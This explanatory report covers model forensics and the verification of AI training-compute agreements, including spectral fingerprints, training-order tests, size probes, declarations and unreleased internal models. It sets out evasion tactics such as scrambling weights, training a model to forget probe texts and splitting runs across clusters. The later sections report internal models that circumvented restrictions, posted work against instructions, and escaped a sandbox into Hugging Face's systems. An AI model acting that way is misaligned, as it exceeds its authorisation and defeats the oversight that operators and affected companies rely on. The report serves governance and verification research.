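# Unreleased and internally deployed AI models as a limit on forensic verification

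## What model forensics examines and what access it needs

Model forensics is the practice of inferring how a developer trained an artificial intelligence (AI) model, and from what, by examining the model's weights or outputs. Many of its methods grew out of disputes in which one developer suspected another of passing off a copied model as new work. A verifier, meaning whoever checks compliance with an agreement or law, could use the same methods. The verifier could be an international body, another state, a regulator or an appointed auditor. It would compare the traces that training left in a model with a declaration, which is the developer's or state's own report of the models it has trained and how it trained them.

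A large language model is mainly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. This long stage is called pre-training. Shorter stages, called post-training or fine-tuning, then turn the model into, say, an assistant or a programmer. During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment. The outputs are what the model produces in use. To produce each token, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and these token likelihoods hold far more information than the single token the user sees.

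Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It is usually estimated as 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, *N* counts only the active parameters.

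Developers can also save effort through distillation, training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). A student that starts from its own random weights picks up abilities from the teacher but copies none of the teacher's weights.

Some developers publish their models' weights (open-weight models), while others sell access to the outputs. A model is unreleased if the public can access neither its weights nor its outputs. Its developer may still deploy it internally, which means using it for the developer's own work, such as coding and research, without offering it to outsiders.

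### Why an agreement might limit training

A rule that applied only to release would not cover internal deployment. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, gives another reason to act before release. Once a forbidden model exists, its owner can copy the weights undetectably and run them on consumer graphics cards. Training a frontier model is much harder to hide because it occupies hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

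Compute also gives the rule a measurable quantity. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use a cap on pre-training compute as their example because the size of a run is sometimes a proxy for the risk of the resulting model. They expect that agreements may later have to cover post-training or the running of finished models. Shavit concedes that his scheme would no longer serve its purpose if large training runs stopped producing the most capable systems.

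A verifier of such a cap might have access to a model's full weights, its token likelihoods, its text outputs, another party's description of it, or none of these.

### Full weights

A model's weights are stored in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. A matrix stretches some directions more than others, and the singular value decomposition separates the directions from the amounts of stretching. These amounts, called singular values, form the matrix's spectrum when sorted from largest to smallest. Models trained separately from independent random starts end up with different spectra. Fine-tuning mostly affects the small singular values and barely changes the large ones, so the spectrum can serve as a fingerprint of shared ancestry.

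A developer who wants to hide that a model was derived from another can scramble its weights without changing its behaviour. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a fingerprint, GhostSpec, designed to withstand this. A language model's attention layers, which relate the tokens of a text to one another, depend on two matrices *W*<sub>q</sub> and *W*<sub>k</sub> only through the product *W*<sub>q</sub>*W*<sub>k</sub><sup>T</sup>. Reordering or rescaling the columns of one matrix, with a compensating change in the other, alters the individual weights but not the product. GhostSpec therefore takes the singular values of this product and of a similar one from the same layer, and matches them layer by layer between two models.

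On a scale from 0 to 1, the method scored Meta's Llama-2-7b at 0.976 against its fine-tuned descendant Vicuna, and at 0.889 against a descendant that other developers had cut down to 1.3 billion parameters. The score was 0.000 against the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B but 0.50 against OPT-6.7b, which is also unrelated, so a score near the middle is weak evidence of whether two models are related. The full test set had 55 pairs, built around only two base models.

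Studies of larger collections support the same idea. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, examined up to 499 models and found that pre-training largely determines the shape of the spectrum, while post-training barely changes it. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, sorted more than 110 pairs of models into those of independent origin, those from the same series, and those built on the same base. Pairs drawn from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, two generations from one developer, had an average score between those of the independent pairs and the same-series pairs. This makes it hard to give a yes-or-no answer, but it probably reflects accurately how developers reuse designs and data.

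All of these are comparisons, so a verifier who suspects that one model descends from another needs the weights of both. If the ancestor is unreleased, the verifier won't have its weights.

Weights carry traces of the training data too. *Classifying the classifier* (2020) trained neural networks to infer features of the training set-up from other networks' weights. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) used released weights to select substitute fine-tuning data that yields a model of similar performance, which is not the same as recovering the original data. *WARP* (2026) estimates what share of the data came from each domain, with a mean absolute error of 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2-Small, both of which are tiny by current standards.

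Training compute is another matter. No tested method appears to exist for inferring a model's total training compute from its weights. The file gives *N* directly, since anyone can count the parameters, but *D* leaves no comparable tally. Several results come near the problem:

- *Diffract* (2026) follows the spectra of attention matrices through pre-training. A long tail starts to form after 20 billion tokens, and at 100 billion and beyond outliers and narrow peaks appear. This is a change of shape, with no formula that turns a spectrum into a token count.
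- *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) estimates from the weights how often a model met certain rare tokens, but reports the answer per trillion training tokens, because the developer of the model in question, Qwen3.8, has not disclosed the total.
- Chen and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning rotates the main directions of the weight matrices. As they raised the share of one fine-tuning dataset from 10% to 100%, the alignment of Llama-3.1-8B with its base fell from 0.976 to 0.889.

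The last of these looks most like a measure of how much training was done, but it covers only fine-tuning and requires the base model. The same researchers also found that different post-training algorithms, run on the same data from the same base model, leave different marks, so a low alignment can't be converted into a number of tokens. A verifier with full weights can therefore check the parameter count N in 6*ND, but needs another source for the number of training tokens D.

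### Token likelihoods

A developer may withhold a model's weights but let outsiders see the probabilities it assigns to text. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use only these probabilities to test whether one model descends from another. The test works because models memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training. Suppose Alice shuffled her training data, as developers normally do, and recorded the order. If Bob's model descends from hers, it will assign somewhat higher likelihoods to examples from late in her run. If Bob trained his model independently, its likelihoods should not correlate with the order of her data, because her shuffle cannot have influenced it.

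The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test uses up to a million short sequences to detect them. Across more than 40 fine-tuned descendants of Pythia and OLMo, two openly documented model families, the p-value (the probability of a correlation at least this strong arising by chance) was at most 10<sup>−8</sup> in all but six cases.

One test used a model's likelihoods to check its declared training data without examining its weights. According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model that researchers often use to study training, was trained on a version of a public dataset with the duplicates removed. But its likelihoods followed the order of the data in the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10<sup>−60</sup>. The documentation was almost certainly wrong, presumably through an innocent mix-up.

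But the tester needs the training data in the order it was used, which few developers of commercial models will hand over. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. Unlike Alice, a hostile developer could sort the examples after the fact to fit the likelihoods and present the result as its shuffle, which would make the p-value meaningless. This is one argument for depositing such records with a verifier before any dispute arises.

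### Text outputs only

Many commercial services return only text. Text can still support comparisons between models, including some methods for identifying a distilled model's teacher, and it gives a rough idea of a model's size.

In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) gave models fragments of 37 famous texts, including *Alice in Wonderland*, and asked for the next word. Larger models remember more of these texts. He condensed each model's results into a single index *z* and fitted a curve to 19 open-weight models of known size: parameters in billions ≈ 41.18 × *e*<sup>0.62*z*</sup>. When he left each model out in turn and predicted its size from the rest, every prediction was within a factor of two of the true size. For closed models, he reports a minimum size, which is the larger of half the curve's estimate and the parameter count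 of the largest model of known size that the target clearly outperforms. This minimum is 433 billion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Lower bounds of this kind can be far below a model's real size. For 16 open mixture-of-experts models, they ranged from 11% to 86% of it. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, instead estimated size using 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity, calibrated on 93 open-weight models. The estimates were similarly coarse, with a 90% interval of about a factor of three in either direction, and the method underestimates the size of a model that refuses to answer.

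Nikolić's method is of limited use for verification because it assumes that nobody has tried to hide a model's size, and Nikolić makes no claim about developers who do. A developer trying to evade a cap could train its model to forget *Alice in Wonderland*. The method again gives the parameter count *N* without the amount of training data *D*, so it does not give training compute.

### Second-hand descriptions

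Quoted figures for a model's training compute usually come from what the developer wrote about the model. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists Alibaba's Qwen3-8B at 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is 6 × 8 billion parameters × 36 trillion reported tokens. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) estimates carbon emissions by applying the same kind of formula at scale to model cards (the documentation published with models), code repositories and papers.

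A compute estimate takes only simple arithmetic, and its accuracy depends on the inputs. To place Qwen3.5 on a chart of compute, *Limite 1B* (2026) had to assume the 36 trillion training tokens reported for the earlier Qwen3, even though Qwen3.5's weights are openly available. The estimate for Limite's own model leaves out reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for good answers. Using such an estimate to verify a model's description is circular, because the inputs come from that description.

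### Recording compute while training happens

If inspectors cannot tell from a finished model how much training went into it, the alternative is to record the training as it happens. Shavit proposed this in 2023, and much of the technical work on verifying training limits goes back to that proposal. Firmware on each specialised chip would interrupt the chip at random moments, copy the part of the model's weights in its memory, and store a short cryptographic fingerprint of the copy. The developer would keep a transcript of each run, with its data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, read the fingerprints, and rerun parts of the training to check that the transcript leads to those weights. Governments would track who owns the chips so that nobody could train on unlisted ones.

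How many chips must an inspector see? Let *q* be the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds incriminating evidence:

*q* = (*H* / *aTC*) × (1 − *e*<sup>−*fT*<sub>m</sub></sup>)

*H* is the size of the forbidden run in FLOP, *a* the FLOP one chip performs in a day, *T* the length of the run in days and *C* the number of chips the developer owns, so the first factor is the share of its chips that the run must occupy. The second factor is the chance that such a chip saved at least one snapshot during a monitoring period of *T*<sub>m</sub> days, at *f* snapshots a day. To catch the run with probability *p*, inspectors must check log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*) chips, multiplied by *T*<sub>m</sub>/*T* because a long run passes through several monitoring periods. For a developer with 100,000 Nvidia H100-class chips, Shavit calculates that 771 inspections a year give a 90% chance of catching a run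 of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP within a month of its end. Smaller runs need more inspections, about 24,300 a year for one the size of GPT-3's (3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP).

Shavit presented this as a design with open problems. It was plausible that a developer could not forge a transcript to fit a snapshot, but this had not been proven. Chips are also used for work such as climate modelling, so some would need exemptions. Hundreds of thousands of chips had already been sold, and many lacked the necessary security features.

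Later papers address parts of the problem. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) develops checks on transcripts, and its goals include catching a developer who trained on more data than it reported or secretly started from an earlier model's weights. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure processors that attach a running receipt to every intermediate result, so that the receipts add up to the total FLOP behind a final set of weights. The weights themselves don't reveal that total, but the receipts would if someone built the hardware and it withstood tampering. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) considers chips that supposedly only run finished models, and calculates that recomputing 3,200 randomly chosen sequences would expose a false account with a probability of about 0.96. In a 2024 survey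 of the field, Scher and Thiergart judged that most such mechanisms still needed years of research, but that inspectors with physical access to data centres could often replace them.

### Nothing

Nikolić had to leave out even some models on public sale. His list gives no size for Google's Gemini Pro, for example, because he could not switch off its reasoning mode. Outsiders cannot examine a purely internal model at all, because they have no weights to decompose, no likelihoods to correlate with a training order and no way to query it. If the developer has not declared the model, they have no description of it either. Every model the developer did hand over may match its declaration exactly while the undeclared one keeps running on the company's own servers.

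## Correct declarations and complete declarations

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the developer had to declare. Anyone judging a forensic finding should first ask whether it is evidence about correctness or completeness. Examining a model can test what the developer said about that model, but it can't show how many other models the developer has.

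Whether a declaration is complete depends on what the agreement requires as well as on the facts. In its safeguards glossary, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2022), which checks that states keep nuclear material to peaceful uses, counts material as undeclared only if the state had a duty to declare it. By the same reasoning, omitting a model that never left its developer's servers makes a declaration incomplete only if the agreement covers internal models as well as publicly available ones.

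### Iraq and the nuclear precedent

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA and let its inspectors check the declarations, a system called safeguards. For about twenty years, inspectors worked site by site, comparing the material at each declared facility with the state's accounts. Richard Hooper, who later managed the reform of this system, wrote in an IAEA bulletin (2003) that the work rested on the tacit assumption that a state's initial report was complete. The agency had the legal right to look further. Governments had rejected a proposal to limit inspections to reported material when they negotiated the standard safeguards agreement. In practice, though, the agency had little ability to find unreported material.

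In 1991 inspectors discovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, although the country had been under safeguards throughout. According to a speaker at the IAEA's general conference that year, the UN Security Council had by then ordered Iraq to declare all its weapons-usable material and the related facilities. Iraq's revised declaration listed fairly accurately the assets it had previously described as peaceful, but left out every site built specifically for the weapons programme. An inspector who checked only the listed items would have found little wrong with them.

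The agency's response was a reform programme called "93+2", which led to the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), a template for a second agreement that each state can sign on top of its first. Hooper lists what the reforms added:

- information about, and access to, the whole nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste
- short-notice access to every building on a nuclear site
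- information about fuel-cycle research, and about the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment
- environmental samples from places the state had not declared, where the agency thinks them necessary.

Most of these concern what a hidden programme would need or leave behind, rather than the declared material itself. Inspectors also began to assess each state as a whole. They compare its declarations with trade journals, satellite images and information from third parties, and ask the government about any inconsistencies.

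The agency still reports correctness and completeness separately. In 2024, 137 states had both agreements in force. For 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For another 61, it concluded this only for declared material. Even the broader conclusion is not proof, since the agency's glossary says absolute assurance is impossible.

### Four claims to verify

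*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts an IAEA framework to rules on AI. The report is a RAND working paper that had not yet gone through formal peer review. It covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months.

Under their scheme, organisations declare which large groups of chips, or clusters, they own and what they used them for. The declarations include model weights, training data and code, which the verifier checks through technology designed to keep them confidential. The verifier then has to establish four claims:

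- 1.A: The declared uses happened as described. This applies to training, to running finished models, and to work that has nothing to do with AI.
- 1.B: The declared uses comply with the rules. A developer might honestly declare training data that contains prohibited biological sequences and hope that nobody notices.
- 2.A: The declared clusters had no other large-scale uses.
- 2.B: No undeclared large clusters exist, either inside known data centres or elsewhere.

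If all four claims are true, no large-scale computing can have broken the rules, with one exception. Baker and colleagues point out that a developer could run half of a violation on unaccounted time in a declared cluster and the other half in a hidden cluster, so that neither half is large enough to count. They suggest leaving a margin, for example by setting the threshold for each check at half the agreement's overall threshold.

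The framework accounts for computing rather than models because chips are easier to track than weights, which take up very little storage space, or electricity, which has many other uses. An undeclared model would therefore show up, if at all, as unexplained computing time. According to Scher and Thiergart, an honest data centre would argue that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run after the verifier has checked its records.

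Forensics is mainly useful for claim 1.A, because it can compare a declared model with the developer's account of its training. It can also help with 1.B if the rule concerns something that leaves a trace in the model, such as the number of parameters or, less reliably, the kinds of training data. It can't check a declaration that a cluster was used for climate modelling all spring, because that work produces no language model to examine. Forensics can't establish 2.A or 2.B, because both require the verifier to look for something it has not received.

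Baker and colleagues similarly argue that testing publicly sold AI products would miss a large disinformation operation or unsafe research inside a company. Even perfect tests for dangerous abilities would not help with a hidden model, because the verifier wouldn't know to test it.

A developer that wants to cheat will choose the easiest way to do it, so Baker and colleagues estimate the overall chance of detecting a violation as roughly the chance of detection at the weakest of the four checks. Better forensic methods would strengthen 1.A but would barely raise the overall chance if the developer could still run a secret model in a known data centre.

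The checks for 2.A and 2.B rely on evidence about chips, power and people, and they need the inspected party's cooperation. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that one state cannot reliably know in detail what another is computing, so checks a state makes on its own are of limited use. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after about five years of serious work. Hooper similarly wrote of nuclear declarations that inspectors cannot deal effectively with completeness unless the state cooperates closely.

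### A developer with six models

Suppose an agreement caps training at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP per model and requires developers to declare every model that took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. A developer has trained six models above the declaration threshold, A to F. It declares A to D and has released A and B. It does not declare E and F, which it uses only internally.

| Model | Availability | Declaration | What forensics could show to be false |
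|---|---|---|---|
| A | Open weights | 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens, random start | The parameter count; the random start, if the verifier has the true ancestor's weights |
| B | Paid service that shows token likelihoods | Fine-tuned from A | Descent from A, if the verifier has A's training data in order |
| C | Internal | 30 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens, random start | As for A, if the developer hands over the weights |
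| D | Internal | 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens, random start | As for A, if the developer hands over the weights |
| E | Internal | None | Nothing |
| F | Internal | None | Nothing |

The verifier can check the most about A. It can count the parameters and compare the model's singular values with those of any model it suspects the developer of copying. But it can't check the declared figure of 15 trillion training tokens. According to the declaration, A took 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is within the cap. If the developer had really used 30 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.26 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and A would break the agreement, but no tested method would recover that total from its weights. Forensics therefore can't fully verify that a declaration is correct, even for a fully open model.

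The verifier could run the training-order test of Kuditipudi and colleagues on B. A negative result would be evidence against B's declared descent from A but would not disprove it, because the test also gave weak results for a few known descendants.

The developer also chooses which files to hand over as C and D, and could supply a weaker model under the name of C. Forensics would then give accurate results about the wrong model. Scher and Thiergart count this among the main difficulties of evaluating another country's models, and suggest checking that the code and weights under evaluation are the same as those in training or deployment.

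Suppose the developer has told the truth about all four declared models and handed over the right files. Every test gives the expected result, and the verifier can correctly report that it found no false statement about A, B, C or D. But the developer has not declared E, a model with 300 billion parameters. Training it on 20 trillion tokens took 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, more than three times the cap. The developer also left out F, a small specialised model that took 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. F is under the cap, but the developer still had to declare it.

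If E and F had no part in training A to D, the tests would give the same results whether or not E and F existed. Passing the tests is therefore no evidence that the declaration is complete. Adding more tests on A to D, or making them more accurate, would not change this.

Accounting for computing time is more likely to detect E. On Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed, E would need about 10,000 chips for three and a half months, the kind of gap that checking claim 2.A should reveal. F would need only about 100 chips for ten weeks. That is far below the scale for which Baker and colleagues designed their framework, so F could escape all four checks.

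### Can a false declaration expose a hidden model?

The example assumed that the hidden models did not influence the declared ones. That may be unrealistic, since developers can use a large model to write training text for smaller ones. Suppose E wrote a third of A's training data, but the developer declared that people had written all of it. If a forensic test found strong signs of machine-written text in A's training data, the verifier would know that the declaration was wrong and could ask which model wrote the text. That question could lead the verifier to E, which the developer had not declared.

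Nuclear inspectors use the same kind of reasoning. Hooper describes resolving inconsistencies between a state's declarations and other information as part of checking completeness. In his example of North Korea, the agency's findings did not fit the country's initial report, and in 1993 the agency's board called for access to two additional sites, which North Korea did not grant. Ten years later, Hooper wrote that numerous inconsistencies remained and that the agency still could not conclude whether the report had been complete. The inconsistencies gave inspectors good reason to doubt the report, but without access they could not establish what was missing.

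An AI verifier would be in a similar position. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous signs of a violation first with a request for clarification, then with focused investigations, more intrusive checks and temporary pauses of computing clusters. A forensic inconsistency could justify the early steps, but it would not give the verifier E's weights, size or training compute.

A false declaration does not always mean there is a hidden model. The machine-written text in A could have come from a competitor's public service, or from web pages full of chatbot answers. The developer may also have made a mistake, as probably happened with the documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped. The verifier would have to rule out such explanations before treating the inconsistency as evidence of E.

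A careful developer could also avoid the false statement. If the agreement doesn't require developers to say where training text came from, the developer can leave the subject out. If the requirement is vague, it can truthfully say that "in-house models" wrote some of the text, and the verifier may take this to mean C and D. So the reply works better when declarations are detailed. An agreement could require developers to name every ancestor of a declared model and every model that produced text used to train it. The developer would then have to reveal E or tell a lie about A that forensics has some chance of catching.

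This would still not reveal F if the developer trained it separately and never used it to train another model. The developer could conceal F without making a false statement about any of the other models, and none of them would carry any trace of it.

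## Listing the models a verifier cannot examine

Even when forensic tests cannot reveal a model like F, the verifier can list the models it knows or suspects exist and note how much of each it could examine. For example, if four declared models passed every test but the verifier knows of two others it could not run, it should report both facts.

Product names are a poor starting point, because one training run can produce many versions and a developer can give one model two names. Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one model. It is safer to start from training runs:

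1. List each run that falls under the agreement, including unfinished and abandoned ones.
2. Under each run, list every version that staff or internal agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own inside the company) have used.
3. For each version, record who can use it, what for and since when.
4. Record what an outsider could obtain: weights, token likelihoods, text, a description or nothing.
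5. Ask which models wrote training text for the models already on the list, and add those.
6. Give every entry a source and a date, and mark entries that may refer to the same model.

The developer's records could answer most of these questions. Before Anthropic gave its staff wide access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it spent 24 hours testing whether the model might damage the company's systems. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* states that the company now requires a similar evaluation before anyone uses such a model internally. These reviews presumably leave dated records, which a verifier could ask to see.

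Without the developer's cooperation, the verifier has to compile the list from public mentions, and it may not be able to tell how many models they refer to. Mathematical results from unnamed, unreleased OpenAI models appeared in February, May and October 2026. They could have come from three models or from successive versions of one, so the list should give a range for the number of models.

### Checkpoints and models awaiting release

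Outsiders rarely get more than a description of an intermediate checkpoint. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety, mentions "snapshots" from various points in training and a "helpful only" version without safeguards. It describes how some of these versions behaved, but readers can't run them. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints, which protects them from theft but means a verifier would need the keys as well as the files.

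Checkpoints matter to a verifier because staff may use them. Anthropic's staff started using an early version of Mythos Preview in February, while most of the test results in the model's system card come from the final snapshot. A verifier who examined only that snapshot would miss the version staff used first.

A finished model awaiting release is easier to deal with, because outsiders will eventually be able to query it. GPT-6 Astra was in this position in August 2026. On 1 August OpenAI published ten mathematical results that it had obtained with "an internal version of Astra, our next major model" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* early evidence that Astra might reach the highest risk level for cyberattacks in its safety policy. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios,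 2026) reported that the company had paused some of its work on the model but still planned to release it.

Until the release on 3 September, outsiders had OpenAI's statements and a selection of Astra's proofs. Since then they have been able to test the public version, which may differ from the internal one. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI kept the model's strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI may also have continued training the model between August and September. A verifier should therefore give the internal version its own entry and ask how the two differ.

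### Models that only staff and internal agents use

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) predicts that companies will use a growing number of their most advanced systems only internally, possibly for their entire time in service. A company can use such a model to speed up its own research, and may reduce outside access to stay ahead of competitors. The paper acknowledges that the public knows little about current practice, so its forecast is based on these incentives.

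Outsiders can obtain only what a company or its staff publish, and in 2026 this was often mathematics. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (20 February 2026) presents an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems. In May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In October it posted hundreds of solutions to open problems, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. Business Today, summarising reporting by Axios, attributes hundreds of proofs to an unreleased OpenAI model.

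Published proofs are a kind of model output, but they are poor material for forensics because the company selects and may edit them. Nikolić's method of estimating a model's size, for example, requires the examiner to choose texts and have the model continue them. The proofs are good evidence that a capable model exists, but an examiner can learn little from them about how its developer trained it.

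OpenAI disclosed on 20 July, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), that the May model, built to work on its own for very long periods, had repeatedly tried to get around restrictions. OpenAI had suspended internal access, added safeguards and then restored limited access. In one case the model had posted a result to a public code repository against its instructions. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. This accident gave outsiders only a single piece of the internal model's work to examine.

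A day later, OpenAI reported a more serious incident in which models under test had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* identifies them as versions of GPT-5.6 Sol that lacked the usual safeguards, along with "an even more capable pre-release model". The incident revealed that another unreleased model existed, but not its name.

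#### The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Evidence about Anthropic's research models is more indirect. Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reports that the company said in August that a Claude model it had not released had strengthened an older result connected to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic stressed that the model had not proved the hypothesis itself.

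On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis while working with Claude. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reported that he posted a four-page statement and the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. He did not publish a version for human readers because, he said, a machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages.

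No outside verification of the proof was complete at that point. Lean can confirm that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but mathematicians still have to confirm that this statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reported that an independent check of the code was still running on the day of the announcement, and that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for a proof, still listed the problem as unsolved. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was nevertheless "98 or 99 percent certain" that the proof was right, according to Engadget.

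Which model Alpöge used matters more for the verifier's list, and his announcement did not name the version. Business Today, again citing Axios, describes it as an unreleased research version. It may be the version that Anthropic mentioned in August. Even a fully verified proof would not show whether the two are the same, so the list should have one entry for an unreleased Claude in August and a second, marked as a possible duplicate, for November.

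### Models tested and shelved

Shelving a model's release does not delete its weights. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan for an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. On 18 November, OpenAI named GPT-6.1 Astra among the models it was holding back because it needed more time, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean muy peligrosos para lanzarlos* (2026). By that account, OpenAI has delayed the model and may still release it.

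Outsiders know the model's name and the general reason for the delay, but they can't query the model. Calling it "shelved" doesn't establish whether the developer has kept the weights, whether staff or agents still run the model, or whether it has written training data for a successor, so a verifier should ask about each.

GPT-6.1 Astra may not be an isolated case. On 24 November Axios published a report based on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Infobae, these sources said both companies had unreleased models much more capable than those they offered to users. They also said that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely, and that one option under discussion was to keep future frontier models for internal use. Neither company had announced such a policy. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers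 at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too...*, OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Such models likely exist, given the number of sources, and neither company denied it in its published reply. But the accounts of the report do not include the models' sizes, training dates or number. A verifier could list "one or more models" for each company, with the date of the report, but would need the companies' help to list each model separately.

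### Models for selected customers

Mythos Preview is the best-documented example of restricted availability. Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version on 24 February 2026. The public learned of the model on 26 March, when *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported a data leak. A wrong setting in Anthropic's publishing system had exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning*. Anthropic then confirmed that some customers were already testing the model.

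On 7 April the company published the system card and announced that it would not make the model generally available, largely because the model can find and exploit security flaws. It offered access, for cybersecurity work only, to organisations that maintain important software. The same day, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a similar model for a small set of companies.

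Mythos Preview was no longer purely internal once customers had access, but it had not been released to the public. A partner can prompt the model and read its answers, so a verifier might obtain text through a partner if the contract allowed it. Anthropic also let outside groups, including government organisations, test the model for dangerous abilities. Such access could support the text-based forensic methods, but comparing singular values would still require the weights.

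### Teachers used only to produce training data

A teacher model may have no users. Its developer can run it for a few weeks to generate training text, train a student model on that text, and never mention the teacher again. At best, outsiders can obtain the student and look for traces of the teacher in it.

The 2026 documents contain only a hint of such models. Anthropic's card states that the training data for Mythos Preview included synthetic data from "other models", without naming them. These could be models Anthropic had already released, another company's models, or models unknown to outsiders. A verifier should add an entry for "teachers of Mythos Preview, number unknown" and ask Anthropic to identify them. Without that entry, the list would suggest that the verifier had looked for hidden teachers and found none.

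### Time between internal use and release

For two of the 2026 cases, public sources give dates for both internal use and release. The table also includes three models that were still unreleased when the latest report on them appeared.

| Model | How it became known | First known internal use | Release | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Leak | 24 February | 7 April, partners only | 42 days |
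| GPT-6 Astra | Published proofs | 1 August at the latest | 3 September, selected organisations first | At least 33 days |
| OpenAI's May mathematics model | Published proof, later a safety disclosure | About 11 May at the latest | None by 20 July | At least 70 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Press report, later confirmed by OpenAI | 28 September at the latest | None by 18 November | At least 51 days |
| Research version of Claude | Published result | August | None by 24 November | At least 85 days, if August and November refer to one model |

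The May date comes from Transformer, which reported that OpenAI apparently disclosed the unauthorised posting at least ten weeks after it happened. The table leaves out OpenAI's February and October mathematics models and the pre-release model in the July incident because they have no public name that would link them to a later release.

Only the figure for Mythos Preview starts from the date when the developer says internal use began. That date marks wide access to an early version, and a smaller group may have run the model earlier. The figure for Astra starts from 1 August, when OpenAI revealed that it was already using the model, so the true delay was longer than 33 days. The end dates are uncertain too. Some customers had Mythos Preview by 26 March, 30 days after staff did, but the general public never got it.

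Using only the two completed cases would understate the usual delay. Both delays were 42 days or less, but all three models still waiting had already passed 50 days. Statisticians call these unfinished waits censored, because only their minimum length is known. An average of completed delays would also leave out any model that its developer never releases.

The delays also affect how often a verifier should update its list. A verifier who relied on public information would not have listed Mythos Preview between 24 February and 26 March. If developers declared their models quarterly, all 42 days before its restricted release could fall between two reporting dates. An agreement could avoid this by requiring developers to report a model within a few days of its first internal use.

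### Developers that stay silent

All the models in the table belong to Anthropic or OpenAI because these companies published results and safety reports that mentioned unreleased models, and some of their employees talked to journalists. The table does not show that the two companies have more unreleased models than Google, xAI or developers in China.

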